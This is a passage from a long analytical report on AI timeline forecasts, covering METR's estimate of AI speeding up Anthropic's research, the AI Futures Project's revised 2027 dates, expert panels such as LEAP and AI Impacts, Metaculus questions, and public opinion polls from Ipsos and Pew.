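| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The AI Futures Project also says that 1.7 puts Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, but by a rough check Anthropic was roughly on schedule in November. The scenario's research multipliers, 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, cover only algorithms, which account for about half of progress. Overall progress is therefore 1.25 times as fast in early 2026 and twice as fast in January 2027, and 1.7 falls between these. The five-month lead must depend on a different way of comparing Anthropic with the scenario.

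Speeding up all AI progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on other things. Suppose half of progress comes from better algorithms and half from more training compute, which grows at its usual pace. Suppose also that researchers and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms. Then multiplying staff output by some factor, with no extra chips for experiments, multiplies algorithmic progress by only the square root of that factor.

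In this example, staff who are 1.7 times as productive improve algorithms 1.3 times as fast, which makes overall progress only 1.15 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithmic progress must be 2.4 times as fast, and staff must be nearly 6 times as productive. Greenblatt's earlier calculation required a tenfold speed-up of engineers to get about the same result. If all Anthropic's researchers really were 12 times as productive, overall progress in the example would be about 2.2 times as fast.

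This helps explain why the forecasters were so surprised. Kokotajlo's median estimate in August was that AI made programmers twice as fast. Even if AI sped up all research work that much, progress in the example would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

### The new dates

Before METR's findings, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will likely arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. They reached these forecasts after comparing several methods.

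| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
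| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method is the easiest to defend because it assumes only that the recent pace will continue, and doesn't require AI to speed up research any further. The two dates depend on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the model's inputs.

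The survey method gives the latest date. That date could be too early, because staff may exaggerate their gains, or too late, because the method extends the reported gains at a constant exponential rate and the forecasters think growth may be faster. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if there is a software-only singularity, a runaway improvement in AI from better algorithms without more chips.

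The earliest date comes from the group's own model. Lifland and colleagues kept its inputs and discarded every simulated future that did not match the November speed-up of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of the futures had reached that speed by November, so the date is based on futures that had been very unlikely in the model. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in the remaining futures. Something in the model was clearly wrong, but the forecasters could not firmly conclude what.

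The forecasters should also check the measurement more closely when a result had less than a 4% chance under a model. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% belief that AI is speeding up progress this much, and METR would report it 70% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't. The forecaster should then raise that belief to only 23%. If METR's rate of false reports were 2% instead of 10%, the belief should rise to 59%. How far a forecaster should move depends mostly on how much they trust METR, and on whether the old model deserved their confidence. Mowshowitz thinks it didn't, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

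The methods also share much of their evidence. Staff surveys, automation levels, benchmark scores and METR's estimate all come from Anthropic, so an error in how the company measures its own progress could move several of the dates in the same direction. With most of the methods, slightly more growth gives a very different answer. If the speed-up rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November and keeps gaining 0.5 every six months, it will be 2.7 in November 2027. If the amount above 1 keeps growing at the same percentage rate instead, the speed-up will be about 9.6.

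### Whether the improvement will feed on itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, but each further improvement may also take more research to find. Whether recursive self-improvement takes off depends on which effect is larger. Suppose one generation of AI takes six months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.7 times as fast as the one before. If each generation needs 1.4 times as much research as the last, development times fall from 6 months to 4.9 and then 4.1. If each needs twice as much, they rise to 7.1 months and then 8.3, even though AI is helping more each time.

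At first, METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and because progress relies so much on growth in computing power. It then found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them might be.

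Chips remain the most obvious limit. An AI that proposes a hundred experiments is less useful if the company can run only ten, and Anthropic cannot build data centres as fast as Claude can write code. METR's reply covers only the next year, so it matters for a 2027 forecast but offers little evidence about 2030. Choosing better experiments can also make scarce computing power go further, so a lot depends on whether AI acquires research taste, the judgement needed to choose them.

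METR measured only well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a correct answer. It doesn't know whether AI is also improving twice as fast at work where the goal is vague. Rodriguez notes that tests could instead understate AI's progress, because its scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster even though it has begun to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. That is a reason to distrust benchmarks, but it's weak evidence about messy work, because mathematicians can check a proof, while research direction, management and most office jobs have no equivalent check.

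Another objection is that growth in AI companies' revenue has slowed, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden doubling in the rate of improvement. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*. That is a twelvefold increase, and Kokotajlo had said that a fourfold rise across AI companies would make him expect shorter timelines. A yearly comparison can hide a recent slowdown, though. Revenue also lags behind research, since much of METR's evidence came from three unreleased models that customers could not pay for.

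### How other forecasters see it

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and now says he was seriously wrong. He says METR's findings make superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, also gives odds of one in three within a year, but his forecast is for AI capable of overthrowing a government, and it assumes nobody slows development. Because the forecast is about capability, it could come true without any government falling. His board seat makes him better informed than most people about OpenAI, but it doesn't give him access to what Anthropic redacted.

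| Forecaster | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Below 50% in 2027 |
| Shlegeris | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
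| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI beyond any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Mowshowitz is among the most alarmed commentators, yet he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He accepts that a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, but notes that METR's estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could appear, or the companies could stop. METR's findings changed his mind only slightly, because he already believed that AI was speeding up research. Whatever happens in 2027 could easily be consistent with both his forecast and the AI Futures Project's higher one.

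Patel's date of 2030 for superintelligence is consistent with Anthropic's acceleration being real but taking several years to produce AI far beyond the best people. Erdil disagrees with the AI Futures Project more sharply. He gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while the group gives a similar milestone at least a 35% chance of arriving a full year sooner. His median of 2040 is for full automation, a later event that also requires AI to take over the remaining work. Because he doubts benchmarks, another year of fast-rising scores on well-specified tasks would change his mind less than evidence that AI could take a research project from a vague question to a useful result.

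## Forecasts by expert panels, superforecasters and prediction platforms

The forecasters who moved their dates into 2027 in November 2026 are a small group, and they share much of their evidence. Larger groups have mostly given later dates. Experts in surveys put the milestones closest to AGI around the middle of the century, while users of the prediction site Metaculus put theirs in 2028 and 2032. These larger groups all answered before METR published its report on Anthropic, some of them years before.

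### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, sending new questions about AI to the same people roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) covers the first three rounds of questions, which 339 experts answered at least in part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

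Experts can earn $2,000 a year for taking part. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, which it can judge because each question comes with rules for deciding what happened. For most quantities, experts give a low, a middle and a high estimate. About half the variation in their answers comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, and the medians don't show this spread.

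### LEAP's dates for AGI

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

Panellists first estimated the chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

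Quoting 2050 alone as the panel's date omits the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall forecast.

| By the end of | Experts' chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

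The calculation is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panellists give chances of 50%, 80% and 95% that AGI arrives before 2100 and, not necessarily in the same order, chances of 20%, 50% and 90% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. If the panellists' paired answers are 50% and 50%, 80% and 20%, and 95% and 90%, their chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 25%. If the pairs are 50% and 90%, 80% and 20%, and 95% and 50%, the median is 45%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

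### LEAP's forecasts of time horizons

In the same wave, the institute asked a shorter-term question: when will AI complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, with 80% success as measured by METR? The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Experts expected AI to handle 3.4-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of 2026, up from 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened.

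Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means a doubling every seven months, the same as METR's original long-run trend. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. By forecasting 2030, the experts therefore assumed either that progress would slow sharply after 2026 or that a good deal could go wrong. Their short-range and long-range forecasts are hard to reconcile unless they had a particular obstacle in mind.

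On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimated horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The horizon would reach eight hours by late October 2026 if it doubled every four months from there, or by about February 2027 if it doubled every seven months. It would take until the end of 2030 to reach eight hours if it doubled only once every three and a half years.

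### LEAP's forecasts of work and daily life

Experts expected AI to spread steadily through work and home life, with no sudden change in 2027. The 2030 forecasts below come from the first three waves, in 2025.

| Measure in the United States | Starting level | Median expert's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% in November 2024 | 18% |
| Ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% in late 2024 | 20% |
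| Adults who use AI daily for companionship or emotional support | 6% | 15% |
| White-collar jobs, compared with January 2025 | | 2% more |

Experts expected AI to assist 8% of US work hours in 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a page on Manifold, where people bet play money on forecasts. For 2030, the public expected a smaller share than the experts did, at 10%. Superforecasters were the most doubtful about self-driving cars, expecting them to provide only 8% of trips.

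The white-collar figure is lower than the 6.8% growth that the recent trend would give. A quarter of experts expected a fall of 4% or more. The institute did not ask how much of the change AI would cause, so these answers are not a forecast of jobs lost to AI.

The work-hours forecast may also be too low because of an error in the starting figure. The survey gave experts a starting figure of 2% for the share of work hours assisted by AI, but a later version of the study behind that number implied about 4.1%. The experts forecast 4% for 2025, a level that the revised study suggests the country had already reached in 2024. Survey respondents tend to adjust too little from a number they are given, an error known as anchoring. If the experts were thinking mainly in multiples, applying their ninefold increase to the corrected figure would give a forecast of 37%. However, the revised study's own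 range runs from 1.6% to 6.6%, so the true starting point is uncertain.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a forecast relevant to Gawdat's prediction of tiny firms that do the work of hundreds. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, panellists estimated when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 5% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

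LEAP's experts think AI could change society greatly without first meeting their definition of AGI. In the eighth wave they gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would at least match that of a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. That impact is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if systems weaker than AGI can have large effects.

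In Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, panellists forecast what would follow if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if progress was slow and about 2.5 million in 2023. Panellists pointed to poverty and weak health systems, which new drugs do not fix. They were much more cautious about medicine than Amodei, who wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

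The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters in the same wave expected average life satisfaction, now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, to stay below 6.1 in every scenario. Many noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely changed it. If they are right, average life satisfaction would be a poor measure of whether AI had changed daily life, because even large changes may barely affect it.

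### AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveys a larger sample but less often. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted in October 2023, used almost the same questions as its 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2,778 researchers surveyed had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, so the survey covers people who build or study AI and leaves out most of the economists and policy specialists on LEAP.

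The survey that the AI Futures Project cites gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming people at every possible task. The researchers surveyed also gave a 10% chance of this by 2027, assuming that science continues without disruption. A smaller survey a year earlier had put the median at 2060. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is the obvious explanation for the change, though the surveys cannot show what caused it.

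These researchers gave the event a 10% chance of happening by 2027, although their median was 2047. They answered more than a year before AI 2027 came out, and did not think such an early date absurd. The event is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, because "every possible task" includes physical ones.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates in surveys of this kind. But it also cites Müller and Bostrom's 2016 paper, which found about a 50% chance of human-level AI by the middle of the century, much the same as the 2023 result. Forecast dates became later between the two and then earlier again. Because each survey used its own sample and definition, it is hard to tell how much opinion changed.

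The same researchers' median date for the full automation of all occupations was 69 years later, and even their 10% date was ten years later, in 2037. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation. The dates for occupations should therefore be no later than those for tasks.

Respondents may think of benchmarks and demonstrations when asked about "tasks", but of a surgeon or a judge, along with the laws and customs around the job, when asked about "occupations". Whatever the cause, the difference in wording moved the median more than five times as much as the year of rapid AI progress between the surveys. The 2047 date deserves less trust than a sample of 2,778 people might suggest, because a larger sample does not correct an error that comes from the question.

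### Metaculus

On Metaculus, anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time. Two of its questions on AGI have run for years, and both depend on a list of tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system must do all of the following:

- pass a conversation test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that imitate people
- get at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to
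- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

The question on the "first general AI system" has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour conversation test, conducted in text, images and sound, with judges who try to catch it out. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, do well in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and solve 90% of a set of programming interview problems on the first attempt.

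In July 2026, the Metaculus list of AGI questions showed forecasts of 23 August 2028 for the weak version, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. The stronger version requires an AI to control a robot well enough to assemble a model car, which probably accounts for a good part of the gap. An AI that could do all the office work in the country would not qualify without this ability.

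AI systems may be able to pass each of the weaker question's four tests some time before anyone tries all four on a single system, because companies gain little from beating a 1984 video game, which is one of the tests. A late date could therefore reflect a lack of interest in the tests. A system that passed them might still be unable to do an accountant's job, so neither Metaculus date is much help in predicting when people's work will change.

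A Manifold market forecasts something closer to daily life, using LEAP's question about work hours. Its odds put the median share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030 between 20% and 25%, slightly above the experts' 18%. They also imply about a 20% chance that the share will exceed half. Traders have bet only a small amount of play money, so a few people could easily move these odds.

### Why these dates are so much later than 2027

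Part of the difference comes from definitions. The AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher only has to do AI research, and a company can reach that milestone without selling the system. LEAP's AGI must be on sale, at a limited price, and beat strong professionals in every office occupation. A company that kept its best models to itself, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, could reach the first milestone years before there was a product for LEAP's panel to vote on.

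But different definitions don't explain the whole gap, because the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is about as demanding a milestone as LEAP's AGI. The AI Futures Project gives the former a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the forecasts of LEAP's experts imply a 20% chance of the latter by 2039.

The forecasts also differ partly because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, while LEAP's experts should allow for pauses, new laws and wars. Suppose an expert accepted a 50% chance of AGI before 2028 without a slowdown. To put the overall chance as low as 20% by 2039, that expert would have to consider a slowdown at least 60% likely and certain to delay AGI past 2039. Few of the panellists' reasons resemble this. Those who expected slow progress more often mentioned energy, training data and the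 limits of current designs.

The age of the survey data probably explains more. AI Impacts' 2023 respondents answered before AI agents could do an hour of programming on their own. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. LEAP asked about AGI in spring 2026, half a year before METR's findings led Greenblatt to say that he had been seriously wrong. The same panel might give earlier dates today. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so its next round on AGI will show how far their forecasts have moved.

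Panellists have changed their forecasts only slightly so far. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, among experts who answered both times, the estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.2 points on a scale where one point separates the "technology of the decade" from the "technology of the century". Superforecasters' estimate started lower and rose 0.39 points.

A wording problem in LEAP made one widely quoted result look more precise than it was. Murphy and colleagues first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. "Rapid" meant AI that outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The blogger titotal, who had earlier criticised the AI 2027 model, explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important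 error in the LEAP survey*.

The two quantities can differ widely. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of progress so fast that 90% of the panel would call it rapid, and a 90% chance of slower progress that only 15% would call rapid. The expected share of the panel calling progress rapid is 9% plus 13.5%, or about 23%, although the expert gives rapid progress only a 10% chance. After readers raised the problem, the institute corrected its report and launch post, according to the comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

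There is only weak evidence that the late dates are due to who answered. About 7% of the experts on LEAP's full list, which the institute had expanded to get enough answers, took part. Staff of leading AI companies were 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered, which would tend to make the dates later. The share of people with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about advanced AI, rose from 14% of those invited to 28% of those who answered, which would tend to make the dates earlier. Murphy and colleagues corrected for both differences, and the main results hardly changed.

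They also compared the four groups of experts and found about as many differences as chance alone would produce. Economists were not clearly more sceptical than people in the AI industry. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and LEAP provides little evidence about the views of the few who had seen the newest unreleased models.

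### The panels' track record

The panels have underestimated how fast AI improves on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that both had significantly underestimated AI progress.

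LEAP's medians have run into the same trouble.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Best score on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics test | 75% by the end of 2030 | 97.6% on the hardest tier by September 2026 |
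| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, or gives substantial help | 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | A claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 |

Some of these results are less striking than they look. The programming test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had between them solved three of the problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. GPT-5.2 was clearly better, but the jump from one solved problem to five exaggerates how much AI as a whole had improved.

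The FrontierMath result is harder to dismiss. In 2025 some LEAP experts cited the low scores on the hardest tier, then under 10%, as a reason to expect slow progress in mathematics. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of those problems. LEAP's question strictly concerns the easier tiers, but a system that can solve almost all of the hardest problems should have little difficulty with those. The Navier–Stokes case alone would not show that the forecast was wrong, because events with a 20% chance sometimes happen.

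Forecasts of faster progress than occurred are easier to find among individuals. One LEAP expert noted that the best FrontierMath score had been rising by about 5 points every couple of months and expected the jumps to get bigger. The score instead stayed at 29% from August 2025 until at least November, before the later surge. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. Several panellists cited forecasts like these, including Amodei's about AI-written code, as reasons for their own caution.

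The record so far is also biased towards showing that panels were too slow. If experts expect AI to reach a score by 2030, it can beat the forecast in 2026, but nobody can call the forecast too fast until 2030 has passed. This helps explain why most of the early surprises were cases of AI progressing faster than forecast. Most of LEAP's forecasts about work, companionship and employment are for 2030 or later, and a panel that underestimates test scores could still overestimate how quickly people change their habits.

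Superforecasters may not remain the benchmark for forecasting accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared them with AI on a large set of forecasting questions in July 2026. The margins of error overlapped too much to show that either was better. Good Judgment, a company that recruits superforecasters and has a commercial interest in their reputation, has disputed how the institute presents such comparisons. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to a summary of an earlier LEAP wave on when AI would beat superforecasters, saying it differed greatly from the full report.

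### Elon University's canvass on life in 2035

Most of these forecasts concern what AI can do or how much people use it. For *Being Human in 2035*, Anderson and Rainie (2025) asked instead how AI will change people themselves. Their centre at Elon University in North Carolina invited more than 2,000 technology experts to respond between December 2024 and February 2025, and 301 did. Of these, 61% expected "deep and meaningful" or revolutionary change in human abilities and behaviour by 2035, and 31% expected moderate change.

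Half of the experts thought AI would change what it means to be human about equally for better and worse, while 23% expected mostly harm and 16% mostly benefit. They were more pessimistic when asked about specific traits, expecting mostly negative effects on nine of twelve, including empathy, mental well-being, the ability to think deeply and people's sense of control over their own lives. They were more hopeful about curiosity, creativity and decision-making.

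Anderson and Rainie make clear that the sample was not random. About 85% of those invited did not answer, and people with strong views may be more willing to write an essay about the future of humanity. The percentages describe only these 301 people and have no margin of error for experts in general. The canvass also has no date earlier than 2035 and no agreed way to measure "deep and meaningful" change, so it can't support or undermine a forecast about 2027.

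LEAP found a similar pattern with a different sample. In its eighth wave, 58% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, and 68% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. The public agreed about relationships, but only 37% expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions.

John Smart, a futurist who took part in the Elon canvass, feared that most people would keep giving up decision-making and other skills to AI systems that were still primitive. A person could make better choices with an AI adviser and still become less able to choose without one. If Smart is right, people could start to lose control over their decisions well before AI meets any of the panels' definitions of AGI.

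## What the public expects, and when

The polling company Ipsos has surveyed the general public in about thirty countries about AI since late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. On average, about two-thirds of people expect AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years, and more than half say it already has.

### The Ipsos question and its results

Ipsos tells people that AI means computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence. It then asks how much they agree with several statements about "products and services using artificial intelligence", including that these "will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3-5 years" and that they have already done so in the past three to five years.

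Ipsos surveyed 19,504 people aged 16 to 74 for the first wave, *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and 22,816 people for the second, *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023). The later figures in the table come from Ipsos (2024), Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). The last column shows the period three to five years after each survey.

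| Survey | Countries | Expect profound change | Say it has already happened | When the expected change is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 28 | 60% | 49% | Late 2024 to late 2026 |
| May–June 2023 | 31 | 66% | 49% | Mid-2026 to mid-2028 |
| 2024 | 32 | 66% | 50% | 2027 to 2029 |
| March–April 2025 | 30 | 67% | 53% | Spring 2028 to spring 2030 |
| 2026 | 32 | 66% | 54% | 2029 to 2031 |

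Expectations vary widely between countries. In 2023, 82% of South Koreans expected profound change, compared with 51% of French people. The gap was even wider for change people had already felt, at 73% in South Korea and 31% in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden. By 2025, more than 80% expected profound change in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*.

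Ipsos weights every country equally in its averages, so Ireland counts as much as India. In 14 of the countries surveyed in 2023, including India, Brazil and Indonesia, respondents were more urban, better educated or richer than the general population. This probably makes the averages too high, because 71% of the most educated respondents that year expected profound change, compared with 58% of the least educated.

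The list of countries also changes between waves, but in the 25 countries that took part in both of the first two, the average share of people expecting profound change still rose, from 58% to 65%. The share reporting that it had already happened stayed at 47%. ChatGPT came out between these waves and seems to have raised expectations well before people noticed much difference in their own lives. In the United States, the share expecting profound change rose from 46% to 57%, while the share reporting it fell from 36% to 34%.

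Expectations have barely changed since then, although METR's 50% time horizon has grown from a few minutes to at least 16 hours. If people's answers depended closely on what AI can do, the share expecting profound change should have risen. The Ipsos results are therefore weak evidence about when any particular capability will arrive.

### Why 66% agreement is not a 66% chance

The share of people who agree with a prediction is different from the average probability they give it. Suppose people agree only when they think the chance is above 50%. Ipsos would report 66% agreement if 66 people out of 100 put the chance at 55% and the other 34 put it at 20%, which averages 43%. It would also report 66% agreement if the 66 put it at 95% and the others at 40%, which averages 76%.

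Ipsos also lets people decide what "profoundly" means. At the end of 2021, before most of them could have used a chatbot like ChatGPT, nearly half said AI had profoundly changed their lives. They may have been thinking of online recommendations, navigation apps or voice assistants. Someone thinking of tools like these could expect another profound change by 2027 without expecting to lose a job or hand any important decision to a machine.

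When Ipsos asked people in the first wave which parts of life AI would change most for them and their families, 35% chose education, 33% safety, 32% employment and 31% shopping. Only 15% chose personal and family relationships, and 13% chose freedom or legal rights, which come first in Gawdat's list. In the United States, 26% chose none of the 13 areas listed.

### Checking the first expectations

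The Ipsos question has no fixed deadline. People who agreed in 2021 expected the change by 2026, and people who agree now expect it by 2031. Two-thirds of people could therefore go on expecting the change indefinitely, even if it never came.

Comparing what people expected in an early wave with what others reported later gives a rough check on the public's forecasts. In late 2021, 60% expected profound change within the next three to five years, and 49% said it had happened over the past three to five. By 2026, the share who said it had happened was 54%. The 2021 expectation was therefore 6 points too high, while a forecast that the 49% would stay the same would have been 5 points too low. The public did no better than a forecast of no change, though the difference is too small to mean much when the countries surveyed vary.

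The expectations of 2023 are further from coming true. To meet them, the share of people reporting profound change would have to reach 66% by mid-2028. It has risen 5 points in three years, and at that pace would reach only about 57% by then. If AI does transform daily life in 2027, this share should start to rise much faster. A 10-point jump in the next survey would be hard to explain by a change in which countries were included, and would be better evidence for the 2027 forecasts than another finding that 66% expect change.

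### Using AI without a changed life

Reported use of AI has grown much faster than the share of people who say it has changed their lives. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026), which draws on Ipsos polling, gives the share of people who used chatbots.

| Region | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | 40% |
| Europe | 34% | 57% |
| Asia-Pacific | 42% | 63% |
| Emerging markets | 47% | 74% |

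In Google's surveys, chatbot use rose by at least 20 points in every region over two years. Over the same period, the share of people in the Ipsos AI Monitor who reported profound change rose only 4 points. The surveys cover different countries, and Google has a commercial interest in showing that people find AI essential, but the difference is large. Many of the new users evidently did not think a chatbot had changed their lives much.

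In Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of its polling, 62% of workers across 32 countries say AI saved them time in the past year. This is useful, but they may spend that time on more work.

The gap between expectation and experience is widest among older people. In 2023, 59% of baby boomers expected AI to change their lives profoundly, but only 34% said it already had. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 69% expected this change and 58% said it had already happened. Older people may be slower to take up AI, in which case more of them should report a change later. They may also be repeating what they have heard about AI.

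### Other people's jobs and one's own

Questions about a person's own job are easier to interpret, because losing a job is a definite event. In 2023, 57% of workers expected AI to change how they did their current job, and 36% expected it to replace that job. When Ipsos asked in 2025 about the next five years, 22% thought it "very likely" that AI would change how they worked, but only 11% thought it very likely to replace them. About a quarter thought replacement somewhat likely, and 56% thought it unlikely. The answers had hardly changed from the year before.

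"Very likely" is still not a percentage. Suppose those who chose it meant an 80% chance of replacement, those who chose "somewhat likely" meant 40%, and everyone else meant 5%. The average chance would then be about 22%. If "somewhat likely" meant only 20%, the average would be about 17%. Either figure would mean losing more than one job in six by 2030. That is a much bolder forecast than that of LEAP's experts, who expected slightly more white-collar jobs in the United States by then.

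People worry more about jobs in general. A poll reported by Reuters (2025) in August found that 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, though people can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it probable. In North America and Europe, people were also more hopeful about AI's effect on their own job than on the job market, according to Stanford HAI. Not everyone's job can be safer than average, but someone who knows a job well may see obstacles to automating it that outsiders miss.

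### Forecasts for 2035, 2040 and the next 20 years

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has compared what the American public and AI experts expect from AI over the next 20 years. It surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, 1,013 experts in the United States who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Stanford HAI reports the results.

| Area | US adults who expect a positive effect | AI experts who expect a positive effect |
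|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| Criminal justice | 19% | 32% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |
| Personal relationships | 7% | 22% |

Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over those 20 years and 5% expected more. Among the experts, 39% expected fewer and 19% expected more. The experts know more about the technology, but their careers depend on it, and writing a conference paper on machine learning doesn't give them special knowledge of labour markets.

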